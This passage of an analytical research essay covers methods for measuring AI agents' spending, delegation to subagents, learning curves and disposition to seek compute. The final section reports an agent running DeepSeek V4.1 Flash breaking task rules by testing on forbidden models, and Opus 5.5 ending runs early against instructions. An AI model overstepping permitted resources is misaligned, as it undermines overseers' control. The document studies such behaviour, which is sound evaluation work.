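The best remedy is to run each task several times and set a random spending cap for each run. In the example above, suppose the cap is either $1 or $10. The easy tasks cost $1 under both caps, so their success rate stays at 80%. The hard tasks succeed 10% of the time under the low cap and 30% under the high one. Overall success is 45% under the low cap and 55% under the high one. The cap changed spending on only half the tasks, so dividing the 10-point overall gain by 0.5 gives the true effect on those tasks, which is 20 points.

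This experiment can't measure the 15 points that scores on easy tasks would gain if the agent spent $10, because the agent never chooses to spend that much on them. To measure that gain, experimenters have to set a minimum instead of a cap, as Jaffe and Sherburn did when they required at least 200,000 tokens of thinking between experiments.

The analyst has to compare runs by the cap they received, not by what they spent. Under the $10 cap, the runs that cost $1 are those on easy tasks, so sorting by cost would bring back the original bias. An agent that knows it has only $1 may choose a quick method, whereas a hidden cap may cut it off halfway through a slow one. Announced caps are therefore more useful for estimating what an agent can do with a given budget.

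An agent may also start subagents, which are other agents that do part of the work. The equivalent test is to run each task with subagents forbidden, allowed and required. Comparing required with forbidden gives the average effect of delegation. Comparing allowed with forbidden also tests the agent's judgement about when to delegate. If delegation raises scores by 10 points on half the tasks and lowers them by 10 points on the rest, requiring it on every task leaves the average score unchanged. Allowing it would raise the average by 5 points if the agent always chose correctly.

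Long runs can differ greatly even under identical conditions. An experimenter can reduce this noise by copying a run midway and continuing the two copies under different conditions, with the same remaining budget for each.

In a July note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) describes each agent by a curve of score against spending. A raw score is enough if the curve is nearly flat beyond some reasonable budget, but if returns to spending are high, the measure has to account for spending.

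### Subagents allowed and required

Zhou and colleagues tested delegation on the serving task. The agent had 12 hours and four GPUs to build software for serving a 320-billion-parameter model. The score was simulated income per GPU-hour, calculated from fixed prices and the requests the software completed. SGLang, a serving system built by people, scored $8.18.

When Zhou and colleagues allowed subagents but did not require them, neither of the two agents they tested started one. GPT-6.1 Sol repeatedly generated reminders not to use any unless explicitly asked. The researchers then required at least five subagent tasks.

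| Agent | Income alone | API cost alone | Income with required subagents | API cost with required subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, high effort | $7.31 | $55.83 | $10.32 | $101.63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum effort | $9.70 | $42.78 | $2.09 | $69.86 |

The two agents divided the work differently. GPT-6.1 Sol started 18 subagents but kept the GPUs for itself, and it gave the subagents small tasks on the slow server that came with the task. When it worked alone, it replaced that server with its own engine within the first hour. Coordinating subagents took about 28% of the main agent's tool calls, and it completed 8 full-length test runs instead of 21. About two thirds of the API cost went to subagents, and much of their output never reached the server. Opus 5.5 started six subagents and gave each one that worked on GPU code or benchmarks its own GPU.

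These results are weak evidence that delegation suits one model and not the other. Each condition appears to be a single run, and the prompt that required subagents also allowed only one heavy GPU benchmark at a time. In addition, Opus 5.5's solo run at high effort stopped after 7.2 of the 12 hours. At medium effort, it worked alone for 9.4 hours and earned $11.07 at an API cost of $90.77, so it earned more and spent less than it did with subagents. Requiring subagents may have helped partly by keeping the agent working. A fairer test would give the solo agent the same $101.63 as the agent with subagents and repeat both conditions several times.

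The solo runs also confirm that an effort setting doesn't determine how much a run costs. For both agents, the high-effort run cost less than the medium-effort one. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer, found that more reasoning per step sometimes shortened the task and sometimes added time and cost without improving the result.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran a better-replicated comparison. In their usual set-up, a separate agent writes the code. They also had Opus 4.8 both design the experiments and write the code, six times on each of eight tasks, with the same limits on chip time and hours. Its compute multiplier was 0.80 when it worked alone and 0.84 when it shared the work, a difference well within the error. Sharing the work cost $190 per run instead of $101, although some of the $190 paid for agents that monitored the experiments.

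Comparing the costs of different models gives only weak evidence of what any one of them would gain by spending more. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as managers of the same pool of subagents, on tasks that no manager could finish alone. The managers' API costs ranged from $0.80 to $92.80, while a score that combined task success with careful management ranged only from 15.3 to 60.0. One manager scored 46.4 for $1.70. But the models have different prices per token, and the costs leave out the subagents' computation, so a manager could look cheap because it delegated more.

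### Where the gains flatten

An agent's progress over a long run can show when using more resources stops improving its results. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, asked agents to post-train a small language model in ten hours on four GPUs. They gave one of the agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, a journal for its results, a library of training advice and a second agent that evaluated its models. With this help, the agent used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as it did without it.

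| Test of the trained model | Score without help | Score with help |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64.7% | 77.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.0% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 3.3% | about 5.6% |

On the easier tests, most of the gain came early. The HumanEval score rose 51.8 points over the first half of the tokens and only 9.8 over the second half. The GSM8K score rose 2.1 points over roughly the last 11 million tokens. On AIME, even the best run solved only one more problem after about 14 million additional tokens, which could easily be chance.

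The gains in the table can't be attributed to tokens alone, because the extra tokens came with the journal, the advice and the evaluator. The flattening within each run is also ambiguous, because GPU time accumulated along with tokens and either could have stopped helping. An agent that had known it would get only half the tokens might also have worked differently from the start.

The agents also seem to have used their budgets poorly. In 1,338 earlier runs of the same kind of task, agents changed their training strategy in only 74 of 3,557 transitions between consecutive training runs. Lim and colleagues copied one run per test midway and told the agent in the copy to switch to a strategy the researchers had chosen. With the same remaining budget, the copy beat the original on all three tests, by up to 17.44 points. When the researchers only asked the agent to reconsider, it kept its strategy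 every time. So a flat curve may mean that the agent is using its resources poorly, not that more resources would be useless. Three copied runs are too few to show how often switching would help.

### Agents and people on NanoGPT

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. According to a history by METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

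*Expenditure horizon* (METR, July 2026) defines its measure as the amount of money at which agents and people achieve the same speed-up. Below that amount, agents achieve a larger speed-up for the same money. An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues, which reports the study's results, says that agents find improvements cheaply at first, but that their progress roughly levels off in the low thousands of dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fall much more slowly.

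METR estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. Suppose an agent achieves a 0.6% speed-up with its first $500, reaches 1% at $2,500 and then stops improving. Achieving the first 0.6% with human labour would cost $1,500, three times as much as with the agent. At $2,500, the agent and people achieve the same speed-up, so this is the expenditure horizon. With $25,000, people would achieve about 10%, while the agent would remain at 1%.

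The Decoder reports that individual models reached horizons in the low thousands of dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 of total human effort. The human estimate is rough. At a constant $2,500 per 1% improvement, the reduction from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes would have cost about $870,000, so either the two estimates cover different periods or the early improvements were much cheaper.

The agents' curve comes from a single run, and even the newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, are no longer the strongest. The results also depend on the code the agents start from. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. After years of competition, the NanoGPT code probably has few easy improvements left, and an agent that starts from code other agents have already improved should find even fewer.

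Agents look much better on fresh problems. Jaffe and Sherburn created new tasks with no solutions available online, and on these Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best human attempts. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. But most of its advantage may also come from easy improvements. None of 540 submissions by 18 models used a component that was new to the literature.

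### Charging the agent for compute

An agent has little reason to economise if its spending costs it nothing. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, put a price on compute in the reward from which a game-playing agent learned. They started from DQN, a standard method for learning Atari games by trial and error, which normally chooses an action 12 times a second. Their version, Compute DQN, also chooses how long to repeat each action, up to eight times the usual length. Its reward over a stretch of play is

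game reward − c × number of decisions

where c is the price of a decision. If c is 0.05, eight short actions cost 0.40 and one long action costs 0.05, so the finer control must earn at least 0.35 more to be worthwhile.

Both versions trained for 40 million decisions, the measure of compute. Compute DQN scored higher on 75% of 46 games, with results ranging from 487% better on one game to 30% worse on another. On average it made 3.6 decisions a second, which Orenstein and colleagues report as 3.4 times fewer than the standard version. When they raised or lowered c, the agent adjusted how often it made decisions.

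Both versions trained with the same compute, but Compute DQN made fewer decisions per second of play, so its 40 million training decisions covered more play. Orenstein and colleagues doubt that this explains its higher scores. The games where it cut its decision rate most weren't consistently those with the largest score gains, and lowering the standard version's decision rate to a similar level improved its scores only slightly.

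*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents by training them on reward per unit of time. On the NanoGPT speedrun, this produced a lower loss than ordinary reinforcement learning did within the same time budget.

### Separating learning from spending

An agent that works through a series of tasks may improve because it remembers useful things or because it spends more on the later tasks. Its learning curve in Wright's sense would plot the cost of a task, at a fixed quality, against the number of tasks it has already done. To isolate learning, an experimenter can keep or wipe the agent's memory between tasks, and either fix the budget per task or leave it free. Suppose these are the success rates on the last ten of fifty tasks:

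| Memory | 1 million tokens per task | Budget chosen by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wiped after each task | 40% | 50%, using 2 million tokens |
| Kept | 48% | 65%, using 3 million tokens |

When agents choose how many tokens to use, memory seems to add 15 points, but the agent that kept its memory also used 50% more tokens. At equal compute, memory adds 8 points. The fixed budget must include the tokens the agent uses to read its own notes, or the comparison will leave out some of the compute that memory uses. The order of tasks should be random, in case the later ones are easier.

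The study by Lim and colleagues comes close to one of these comparisons. Removing the journal while keeping the other help and the same ten hours on four GPUs lowered the average score from 48.6% to 43.1%. Most of the difference came from HumanEval, which fell by 12.6 points. With three runs per condition, the standard error of that difference is about 5.5 points, so the effect is suggestive. The study did not limit tokens equally across conditions. The journal also held notes from within a single long task, so the result doesn't show that agents learn from one task to the next.

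*NanoResearch* (2026) describes a research system that carries skills and memories from one round of work to the next. The table shows its average resource use per research topic.

| Round | Tokens | API cost | GPU cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117,000 | $0.65 | $3.51 | $4.16 |
| 2 | 92,000 | $0.28 | $2.26 | $2.54 |
| 3 | 73,000 | $0.24 | $1.19 | $1.43 |

If experience is measured in rounds, total cost fell by about 49% per doubling and token use by about 26%. Three points are too few to establish a learning curve. Shorter GPU use accounts for 85% of the fall in total cost. API cost fell faster than token use, so the average price per token must have fallen, perhaps because more tokens were cached.

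Memory isn't the only possible cause, because the system develops its skills and its policy for choosing actions at the same time as its memory. If later rounds return to similar topics, it may also be reusing old results instead of working more efficiently. A third round with the memory wiped, compared at the same research quality, would show how much memory contributed.

Spending on memory can take several rounds to lower an agent's total cost. In its first round, NanoResearch cost more per topic than EvoScientist, a rival system that cost $2.94. For a user with one topic per round, NanoResearch's total cost would first fall below EvoScientist's in the third round, when NanoResearch would have cost $8.13 and EvoScientist $8.83.

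### Averaging practice curves

Researchers usually average learning curves over many agents or tasks to reduce noise, but averaging can change the shape of the curve. Psychologists long believed that the time people take to do a task falls as a power of the number of times they have practised it. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that this power law was largely a result of averaging, and that exponential curves fitted individual people's data better.

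Suppose practice can remove part of an agent's cost, and after n tasks the fraction of that part still left is e^(−λn). Each agent learns at its own rate λ. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common skewed bell shape, with shape parameter k and rate parameter θ, the average over all agents is

(1 + n/θ)^(−k)

When n is much larger than θ, the average is almost exactly a power law with exponent k, although no individual agent follows one. With k at 0.322, the average falls by 20% each time n doubles, the same rate as in Wright's curve for aircraft labour. The average falls more slowly as n grows because the fast learners soon have nothing left to gain, so the slow learners account for a growing share of the remaining improvement.

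An averaged curve can be a poor forecast for a single agent. With λ at 0.1, an agent's removable resource use falls by 95% between its 10th and 40th tasks, while the averaged curve falls by only 36%. Analysts should therefore fit a separate curve for each agent and type of task before averaging. Averaging the logarithms of removable resource use is also safer than averaging the raw values, because it preserves both exponential and power-law forms.

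### Payoff and disposition

An agent can gain a lot from a resource without tending to seek it. Opus 5.5 earned 41% more when it was required to use subagents than when it ran solo at the same effort setting, but it started none when it was free to choose. It also ended its solo run early at four of five effort settings, despite instructions to use the whole budget. GPT-6.1 Sol did better without subagents, but its reminders to itself were about whether anyone had asked for subagents, not whether subagents would help.

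High resource use doesn't prove that an agent is disposed to acquire resources either. Compute DQN's decision rate depended on the penalty its designers chose, and an agent that isn't penalized for using tokens may use many of them just because they sometimes help with the task.

To measure an agent's disposition to seek compute, an experimenter would let it choose how much to use and vary how much the compute is worth. The experimenter might offer extra compute at several prices, including on some tasks where more compute can't raise the score and the agent is told so. If the agent takes no extra compute on those tasks, it was probably seeking compute only for its effect on the score. If it still takes extra compute, that would be evidence of a more general tendency to seek it.

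The experimenter should also record the agent's attempts to get forbidden resources. Zhou and colleagues saw one in an informal run of an earlier version of a task, when an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash broke the rules by testing its software on models outside the permitted set. Those models were useful for the task, so this one case shows that the agent would break a rule to do the task better, but not that it sought resources for their own sake.
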